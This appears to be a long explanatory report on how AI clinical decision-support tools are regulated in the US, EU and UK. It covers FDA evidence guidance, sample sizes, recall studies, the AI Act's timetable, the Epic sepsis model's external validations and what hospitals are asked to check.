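A tool can also appear accurate because it avoids difficult cases. Many devices reject poor-quality input, and the FDA warns that the rejected cases may be the hard ones. Suppose 100 patients have a disease. The software rejects ten of their images and detects the disease in 81 of the other 90. The maker could report a sensitivity of 90%, but if the ten rejected cases count as misses, it is 81%. The FDA recommends that makers report how many cases the software rejects and repeat the analysis under this worst-case assumption.

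The Disease X example does not fully follow the FDA's own advice. The model's sensitivity was 87% on data the developers held back during development and 84% in the separate test. In the table comparing the model with its predicate, an older device that scored 82%, the FDA uses the 87% and concludes that the model performs better. Using the 84% removes most of that advantage, and the confidence intervals overlap. The example also doesn't show that the two devices were tested on the same patients, which the FDA recommends elsewhere in the draft. It labels the training hospitals A and B and the test hospitals A to E. If the shared letters refer to the same hospitals, about two-fifths of the test patients came from hospitals that had supplied training data. The example is fictitious and mainly illustrates a format, but the FDA should correct these points before it finalises the guidance.

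### How many patients are enough?

The draft calls for a justified sample size but gives no figure. Suppose a maker expects a sensitivity of 0.90 and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A common approximation for the number of patients with the condition is:

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) ÷ 0.05² = 138.3

The maker therefore needs 139 patients who have the condition. If 10% of the clinic's patients have it, the maker has to enrol about 1,390 people to find them. In the earlier antibiotic example, a quarter of the infections were resistant, so about 560 patients would be enough.

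A study of this size gives a reasonable estimate, but it may be too small to support a claim of at least 85% sensitivity. If the tool's true sensitivity were 90%, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval would reach 85% in only about one such study in three. To have an 80% chance of reaching it, the maker would need about 360 patients with the condition, or 3,600 patients in total at 10% prevalence.

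The developer could save time by selecting stored records of patients known to have the condition. These records can be used to estimate sensitivity, provided they include mild and unusual cases. But the proportion of patients with the condition will no longer match the proportion in the clinic, so the developer cannot calculate the positive predictive value directly from the sample counts.

Claims about subgroups require more patients. To estimate sensitivity separately in men and women with the same precision, the maker needs 139 cases of each sex, or about 2,780 patients at 10% prevalence. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, made a similar calculation for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays and arrived at 2,798. They also examined 21 datasets from published tuberculosis studies and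 found that 14 were probably too small to compare the sexes. Smaller groups require even more patients. If a group makes up 14% of patients, the maker needs almost 10,000 people to find 139 cases within it.

The FDA wants results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment, but it expects a statistically adequate sample only for groups about which the maker makes a specific claim. For other groups, the maker should include a reasonable number of patients. In the FDA's Disease X example, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the sample, or about 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, as in the whole sample, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 cases. The FDA left the confidence interval blank, but it would run from roughly 59% to 95%, so a reader could learn very little from the figure about how the device performs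 in this group.

An overall result can conceal large differences between patient groups. Walston and colleagues calculated how badly a product could perform in one group without changing its overall score. With an overall sensitivity of 84% and women making up 47% of patients, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66% if the software missed no cases in men. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, sensitivity could be zero while the overall figure stayed at 85%. (Strictly, the 47% and 14% should be shares of the patients who have the disease.) These are mathematical worst cases, and Walston and colleagues do not claim that any product performs this badly, but a maker that publishes only the overall figure has not ruled it out.

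### Usability, labelling and the model card

A device that passes its accuracy tests can still cause harm if people misunderstand it. Under the FDA's final guidance on human factors, the maker identifies critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. If there are any, the maker tests whether representative users can do them safely. For the antibiotic tool, one such task might be noticing that the recommendation did not account for a missing allergy record.

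If there is no critical task, the maker may not have to submit a human factors report. In the draft, the FDA still encourages usability testing if the maker relies on a label or screen message to control a risk. The test should show that users can find the information and apply it to a decision. The maker should also test explanations and visualisations, such as a heat map of the areas that influenced a result, because the FDA says they can significantly mislead users if they are badly designed.

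Federal regulations require labelling with adequate directions for use. To help satisfy them, the draft recommends that the label say that the device uses AI and explain:

- what input the model needs, and what the output means;
- where the development and test data came from, and how many patients they covered;
- how accurate the device is, with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups;
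- any known limitations, such as a rare form of the disease that few training patients had;
- how to install the device and check that local data are compatible.

Small differences in how fields are defined can make data incompatible. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other what patients report about themselves.

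A model card is a short summary of this information in a standard order. The FDA provides an outline and a completed card for Disease X, but does not require the card or its format. The completed card covers the model's version, intended users, test results, exclusions and risks. According to the card, only 10% of the patients in development and testing were under 40, so the model's performance in that group is uncertain. A doctor could therefore treat a negative result in a younger patient with more caution.

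The developer may also describe how it will monitor the device after release, and may seek advance permission for planned changes to the model. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on such changes.

### What the public records contain

Outsiders cannot see a maker's full application, but they can read a summary for most authorised devices on the FDA's website. Several research groups have used these summaries to examine the evidence behind AI products.

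*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices. The table shows how many summaries omitted basic information.

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---:|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Number of patients or samples | 53.3% |
| When investigators collected the data, relative to the study | 55.9% |
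| Number of sites | 81.6% |
| Demographic characteristics | 95.5% |

Only six summaries described a randomised trial. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. At 10% prevalence, about 30 of 300 patients would have the condition, far fewer than the 139 in the calculation above. Some makers probably included a higher proportion of patients with the condition, but readers can't check this when the summary doesn't describe the sample.

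*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined public records for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. About 56% had a reported clinical performance study, 24% had none, and the information was missing for the other 20%. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that only three of the devices authorised by early December 2025 had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

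Published research fills only some of the gaps. Walston and colleagues collected 545 peer-reviewed studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic subgroup and the product's performance in it. Recent studies were not clearly better than older ones, and manufacturer-sponsored studies were no better or worse than the rest.

The audits show what the FDA authorised, and what it let makers leave out of public summaries, under the same legal standards that apply now. Most of this evidence does not show whether makers follow the 2025 draft. Windecker and colleagues' records end before the FDA published it.

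### Do devices with less evidence have more recalls?

Two studies compared these public records with recalls. A recall can mean removing a product from the market or correcting its software or instructions, so it does not necessarily mean that the device harmed anyone.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| End of data | November 2024 | August 2024 |
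| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group with less evidence | No reported validation | Missing information about a clinical study |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time to recall |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. The 60 recalled devices had 182 recall events, 109 of them caused by problems with diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. A US health department spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

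Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the dataset that Windecker and colleagues had assembled. Before adjustment, their figures look similar to Lee's. Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Most of this difference disappeared after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both estimates. Ren and colleagues describe missing information as a risk factor, but they used that term for any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk, and their interval for missing information includes no effect.

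Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with a physical device, but 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. If makers of combined products are also less likely to report a clinical study, some of the extra recalls that Lee and colleagues link to missing validation may come from faulty hardware. The 2.1% figure is also more relevant to most decision-support software.

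Ren and colleagues' results give some support to the FDA's emphasis on usability. Devices with reported problems in how people used them had about three times the hazard of recall, although the interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Better accuracy testing alone would probably not have prevented those recalls.

Both studies are also limited because they had to classify devices by their public summaries, which may leave out studies that makers gave the FDA. Makers can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A 510(k) applicant can even file a short statement instead of a summary, promising to supply the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. So a study's absence from the public record does not prove that the maker never did one, and neither its absence nor its presence proves how well the device works. *The fairness paradox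 in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that a summary can contain plenty of technical detail and still give outsiders little they can use to assess a device.

The gap still matters to a hospital considering the product, because its staff cannot judge whether the evidence applies to their own patients without knowing the number of patients studied, the study sites and the subgroup results. They can ask the maker for the full study report, which the maker is free to share even when the FDA is not.

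## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom require before sale?

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding law and has applied in every member state since May 2021. It treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. EU device law has no exclusion like the one Congress wrote for decision-support software, so software can be a device even if a doctor has time to review the basis for its recommendations. In 2017, under an older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The ranked list of antibiotics for a stable patient, which US law leaves unregulated, is therefore a device in the EU. Software that only searches treatment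 guidelines is generally not a device.

To sell a device, the maker must show that it meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements and then put a CE mark on it. The mark is valid throughout the EU.

### Rule 11 and the notified body

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

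The maker of a class I program can itself declare that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, a notified body must review the product first. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file, although in the middle classes it may examine only a sample of the company's products. No EU agency makes a decision comparable to an FDA clearance.

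Read literally, Rule 11 puts much software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious illness could kill someone. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national regulators, reads the rule more narrowly in MDCG 2019-11, its final, non-binding guidance on software. The group revised this guidance on 17 June 2025, according to Sobande (2025). The guidance grades risk by the same two questions as the IMDRF.

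| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

An antibiotic tool for suspected bloodstream infection probably drives management in a critical condition, so it falls in class IIb under the table. A cautious notified body might still ask for class III, citing the wording of the law. The maker would then face a full examination of the product's file and would be presumed to need a clinical investigation, so it would do well to settle the class before designing its study.

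The table has no class I entries, so nearly all decision-support software needs a notified body. Some older programs that were in class I under the previous directive are still on sale without one. Under the MDR, their makers can keep selling them until 31 December 2028 if they applied to a notified body in time and have not significantly changed the design or intended use.

### What a clinical evaluation must contain

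Every device needs a clinical evaluation, whatever its class. The MDR requires the maker to plan the evaluation, gather and appraise the relevant clinical data, fill any gaps with new data, and report whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The maker must also keep the evaluation up to date.

MDCG 2020-1, final guidance from March 2020, explains how to do this for software. It is not binding, but notified bodies use it. Its three parts closely follow the IMDRF's N41, so a maker that has organised its evidence around N41 for the United States can reuse that structure. The MDCG calls analytical validation "technical performance" and clinical validation "clinical performance", and it places usability and cybersecurity under technical performance.

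A correct diagnosis or prediction can itself count as the benefit, so a maker does not always have to show that patients lived longer or left hospital sooner. The guidance also does not require a prospective study for every product. Comparing the antibiotic tool's past recommendations with later culture results might therefore be enough to support a modest claim. If the maker advertises that patients get an effective drug sooner, it needs a study that measures how long they wait for one.

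European rules are stricter than US rules about using evidence from another product. A maker may rely on another device's clinical data only if the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, and the technical comparison includes their algorithms. The maker also needs sufficient access to the other device's data. An old rule-based antibiotic program might serve as a predicate for a machine-learning tool in a US 510(k) application, but it would hardly count as equivalent under the European rules.

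MDCG 2020-1 predates the current generation of language models and gives no method for scoring a paragraph of model output. The maker has to decide which claims in the output need support, who will judge them and what error rate is acceptable, and then persuade the notified body that these choices are sound.

### A generative tool with a European certificate

At least one company has done so. Prof. Valmed, from the German firm Validated Medical Information, answers clinicians' questions with text generated from a curated library of medical documents and shows its sources. The company says the product is certified in class IIb under the MDR. MedTech Dive's report that no regulated generative device was on the market is therefore true of the United States but not of Europe.

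The evidence behind the certificate is harder to find. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so the maker of a class IIb program can keep its clinical evaluation report confidential. An outsider can infer from the certificate that a notified body found the evidence sufficient for the stated intended use, but not how many questions the company tested, who judged the answers, how often the answers were wrong or whether doctors noticed the errors. Another maker would need those details to learn from the case.

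### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, also binding law, regulates AI in many industries. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU laws and needs a third-party assessment. The MDR is one of those laws, and it requires such an assessment for software in class IIa or above. AI software that Rule 11 places in those classes is therefore high-risk under the AI Act.

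The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. When they do, the maker of the antibiotic tool will have to meet these, among others:

- Data governance: training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must look for possible bias and take account of the geographical setting in which it will sell the tool.
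- Accuracy and robustness: the instructions must state the tool's accuracy and how the maker measured it. The tool must also withstand faulty input and attempts to manipulate the model. The Act sets no minimum score.
- Human oversight: the design must let the doctor understand the tool's limits, interpret its output and override it. The Act names automation bias as something that overseers must be able to keep in mind.
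- Logging: the tool must automatically record events that help people trace a failure. The maker must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Technical documentation: the file must describe the design choices, the origin and labelling of the data, and the tests, in enough detail for an assessor to check compliance.

The EU AI Act uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, a usage the FDA asks companies to avoid. A company that writes one file for both the EU and US markets should define the term on the first page.

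Testing for bias can require sensitive information, such as ethnicity, that data protection law restricts. The EU AI Act already allowed some use of this information, and amendments adopted in 2026 widen the legal basis for using it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The maker of the paragraph-writing version of the tool may also not know what data the foundation model was trained on. Separate provisions of the Act require developers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. This information helps, but it is not a full account of the training data, and the maker remains responsible for the finished product.

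### One technical file for two laws

The maker does not need two certificates or two quality systems. The AI Act lets it add the extra material to the documentation that the MDR already requires, and the notified body checks both in one assessment. The main guide to combining the laws is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers that the MDCG wrote with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The guidance is final but not binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of the guidance, adds that the AI Act does not change a product's class under the MDR and that the combined file must still cover both sets of requirements in full.

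For the antibiotic tool, the file might look like this:

| Part of the file | Content for the MDR | Addition for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Intended use, patients, users and setting | How the model works and why the developers designed it that way |
| Risk management | Harm from a wrong, late or missing recommendation | Risks to fundamental rights, such as worse advice for one ethnic group |
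| Data | Clinical data that support the maker's claims | Origin, labelling, gaps and possible bias in the training and test records |
| Testing | Verification, validation and clinical evaluation | Accuracy figures for the instructions; tests of robustness |
| Instructions | Directions, warnings and known limits | How the doctor can oversee and override the tool |
| Records | Plan for monitoring after sale | Design of the automatic logs |

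Much of the work overlaps. A single study that compares the software's recommendations with culture results at several hospitals could support both the clinical evaluation and the accuracy figures. The maker would still have to do some work only for the AI Act, such as documenting how the training records were selected. If nobody recorded this at the time, it is hard to reconstruct three years later.

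### Which dates bind medical AI?

The AI Act's original timetable applied the high-risk requirements to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. That date is no longer valid. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, replaced it with 2 August 2028, to give time for the necessary standards and support measures, as the European Parliament explains in its official summary. Parliament announced its approval on 16 June 2026 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). (The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) gives the old date for devices as 2 August 2026, which was the date for other high-risk systems.)

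Summaries of the Omnibus give an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for "stand-alone" high-risk systems, which can mislead makers of medical software. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the term refers to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education. An antibiotic program is high-risk because it is a medical device, so the 2028 date applies even if the program runs without hardware and is stand-alone in the ordinary sense. It is less clear which date applies to a tool for triaging emergency patients, because that use is also on the separate list, and a careful maker would plan for 2027.

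| Date | What happens | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The MDR decides whether a tool may go on sale in the EU | Law in force |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements apply to the listed sensitive uses | Law, with a future start |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements apply to AI medical devices that need a notified body | Law, with a future start |
| 31 December 2028 | Transition ends for older class I software that now needs a notified body | Law |
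| No date yet | Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements cease to apply directly to devices | Proposal |

The last row comes from a separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The reform would also amend the AI Act, which lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Products in section A, where medical devices are now, must meet all the high-risk requirements. For products in section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few provisions of the Act apply directly. The Commission wants to move medical devices to section B. It also wants to put some software in lower risk classes, which could mean that notified bodies no longer assess it.

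In June 2026 Parliament expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal, and on 25 November Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December instead. Health ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 8 December, according to SigmaLive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, so the reform is not yet binding. A maker planning a 2029 launch has to prepare for the AI Act as it stands, though some of that work may prove unnecessary.

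### Duplicated rules or a gap in device law?

The proposal continues a dispute that the Omnibus left open. Parliament had wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into the laws on particular products. The Council wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed, as MedTech Europe's newsletter reported. The compromise lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product law overlaps with them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, but the duties stay unchanged until the Commission uses that power.

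MedTech Europe, an industry association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a separate pathway for a device's AI component would repeat existing requirements without adding a meaningful check for patients. It gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in pathology samples. Device law already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety throughout the product's life and monitor the product after sale. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, also supports the move to section B.

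*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the patients' group Health Action International, warned during the Omnibus negotiations that a similar amendment would leave medical AI labelled "high-risk" but without any meaningful high-risk obligations. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants to keep the current arrangement because the AI Act already lets device makers simplify their paperwork and the MDCG has published guidance on it.

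CPME's point weakens the industry's example. The AI Act does not require the pathology company to go through a separate pathway, since the same notified body can assess a single file. The company still has to learn a second set of definitions and produce new documents, and notified bodies need staff who can judge them, but this is less work than doing the whole assessment twice.

Health Action International's warning also needs a qualification, because moving devices to section B would leave the MDR in place, including its clinical evaluation and notified bodies. The AI Act has no equivalent of the clinical evaluation, so a tool that gave accurate but useless advice could satisfy it more easily than the MDR. The move would remove the AI Act's detailed rules on representative training data, automatic logs and automation bias, which the MDR lacks, although it does require software to be reliable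 and repeatable. It would also remove the AI Act's duties on hospitals, such as assigning competent people to oversee a high-risk system, because the MDR mostly regulates companies.

The German Medical Association (2026) would prefer to drop the move altogether. Failing that, it wants lawmakers to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of those who use them, into the MDR. This would give industry a single law and preserve the substance of the rules. Health Action International, however, does not think copying the requirements into device law would close the gap. The effect depends largely on whether the requirements appear in the law itself or the Commission adds them later. According to the Council's June report, several member states supported a single framework under device law, but some wanted the Commission to have stronger powers to set AI requirements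 within it.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus is mostly cosmetic, because it postponed those demands without changing them. Her view of the Omnibus is largely right for medical devices. The antibiotic tool's maker got another year but will have to prepare much the same documentation.

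### The United Kingdom's route to market

Great Britain's binding law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, still follows the EU directives that the MDR replaced. It has no Rule 11, so much decision-support software falls into class I and needs no outside review before sale. The maker must still carry out a clinical evaluation, keep a technical file and register the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). An "approved body", the equivalent of an EU notified body, assesses software in higher classes. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which has no equivalent law.

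A maker can sell a CE-marked device in Great Britain without getting a British mark. This lasts until 30 June 2030 for devices certified under the MDR, and until 30 June 2028, or the certificate's expiry if that is earlier, for devices that rely on the old directives. In early 2026 the MHRA consulted on accepting CE marks indefinitely, but these dates stand unless ministers change the regulations. The government also plans to put more software in a higher risk class and to create a route for devices that regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States have already authorised.

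Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so changes to the MDR affect it directly. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers the Commission's proposed reform.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist and specialist in medical AI. The commission took evidence from the public, clinicians and companies over the following winter, and the MHRA asked it to recommend a new framework during 2026. Its role is advisory, so its recommendations are not requirements for manufacturers. The MHRA has also run supervised trials of generative tools.

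### The antibiotic tool in three markets

The first row of the table describes the ranked list for a stable patient. The other rows describe the version that names one drug for a suspected bloodstream infection.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, not urgent | Not a device | Device, probably class IIa | Device, probably class I |
| Single drug, urgent | Probably a device under FDA oversight | Device, class IIb or III | Device, probably class I |
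| Who reviews the urgent version | FDA | Notified body | Nobody, if it is class I |
| What the maker must show | Substantial equivalence, or safety and effectiveness | Safety, performance and clinical benefit | Much the same as in the EU, but judged by the maker |
| Public summary of the evidence | Usually | Only in class III | None required |

The EU is much stricter than the United States about the ranked list. A company could sell it in the United States with no evidence, but would need a clinical evaluation and a notified body's approval to sell it in the EU. The requirements for the urgent version are closer. The FDA's draft guidance is more specific about statistics and test sites. European guidance leaves more to the notified body, but the maker has to justify the product's clinical benefit directly instead of comparing the product with a predicate. The urgent version would influence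 the treatment of people who might die within days, but a company could probably still sell it in Great Britain on its own declaration.

Suppose the maker has tested the tool's resistance warning at three American hospitals and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, as in the earlier example. A European notified body should ask whether those results apply to European patients. Resistance to many antibiotics is far more common in parts of southern and eastern Europe than in the north, and one CE mark covers all these regions.

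Even if sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, missed resistant infections would be a bigger problem where resistance is common. At a hospital where 50% of infections resist the usual drug, about 82% of warnings are right, but one in nine patients without a warning has a resistant infection. At a hospital where only 5% of infections resist it, the figure is less than one in a hundred. A doctor who relies on the lack of a warning will give patients with missed resistant infections a drug that probably won't work. The maker could limit the intended use to hospitals with low resistance, or test in both settings and print the results for each in the instructions.

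## What should a hospital check before using a tool?

A regulator or notified body judges a tool on evidence from a limited number of hospitals, so a hospital that wants to use it has to find out whether those results hold for its own patients. If the tool is exempt from device review, the hospital may be the first party other than the maker to check it.

### Why results differ between hospitals

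The antibiotic tool may have worked well at the three hospitals in the maker's study but may work less well elsewhere. A cancer centre's patients have weaker immune systems and have taken more antibiotics, so resistance there is more common and follows different patterns. Another hospital may record penicillin allergies in typed notes instead of the coded field that the software reads, and the tool will treat those patients as having no allergy. At a third, the laboratory may report kidney function two hours later, after the doctor has had to choose a drug. A warning threshold that produces ten alerts a day at one hospital may produce forty at a busier one, where nobody has time to read them.

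The model could be identical in all these hospitals. The differences come from the patients, the records and the way people work, so the maker may not discover them in its own tests.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

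In June 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, meaning that people outside Epic tested it on patients whose data had not been used to build it. The retrospective study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

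The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. MedCity News (2021) wrongly described this as classifying 63% of patients correctly.

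*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the alert threshold in the study, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and 12% of alerts were correct. These figures imply that the model flagged about 6,900 hospitalisations but missed about 1,700 of the roughly 2,500 with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about the reference standard, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under that definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used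 antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

Later studies found the same problem outside Michigan. At nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues combined three studies and got 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. They found a smaller gap for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death and averaged 0.79 in outside tests, close to Epic's 0.80. But its results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across patient groups and hospitals, so a hospital could not have relied on the average.

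Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each site's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It performed better than the original at every site, but its performance still varied between sites.

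| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of tested cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases caught if those left out count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

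The last row is calculated from the study's other figures. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. A hospital with a slow laboratory will have more of these patients, and they get no reliable warning.

The researchers suggest other reasons for the differences. The model seems better at detecting infections acquired in the community than those acquired in hospital, and it did worse at the two sites that consisted only of a large specialist centre. The threshold row matters most in practice, because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its tested cases.

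Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### What guidance asks of hospitals

In the United States, the main guidance for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. CHAI (2025) announced their joint *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* on 17 September 2025. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is final but not binding.

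The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals have policies on local validation and monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The recommendations are deliberately general, so that hospitals at any stage of adopting AI can use them. A hospital still has to decide how many patients to test a tool on and what result is good enough. According to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, the two organisations planned to add a playbook by the end of 2025 and a voluntary certification programme later.

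England has firmer requirements, set out in two standards on clinical risk in health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy the systems. Both are information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and the NHS treats them as mandatory. The maker appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, keeps a log of hazards, and writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The hospital then does the same for its own installation, starting from the maker's documents.

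For the antibiotic tool, the maker's log might list the hazard that the software recommends penicillin to an allergic patient, and give a check of the coded allergy field as the safeguard. The hospital's safety officer would know that emergency department staff type allergies into a note instead of that field, so the safeguard would not work there. The standards do not set a minimum accuracy, but they require someone to look for such problems before launch. That requirement is especially useful for class I software, which has had no outside review.

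### The US rule on disclosing how a tool works

A hospital can plan a better test if it knows how the maker built the tool. For a short time, US rules required makers of health-record software to disclose this. ONC (2024), the federal office responsible for health IT, created the requirement in its HTI-1 final rule, and it applied to software the office certified. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

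From January 2025, developers had to give users information on 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC has now repealed both requirements. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would also have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 but still ends the disclosures, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its effective date as 28 December 2026, and the disclosure duty remains law until then.

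ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside.

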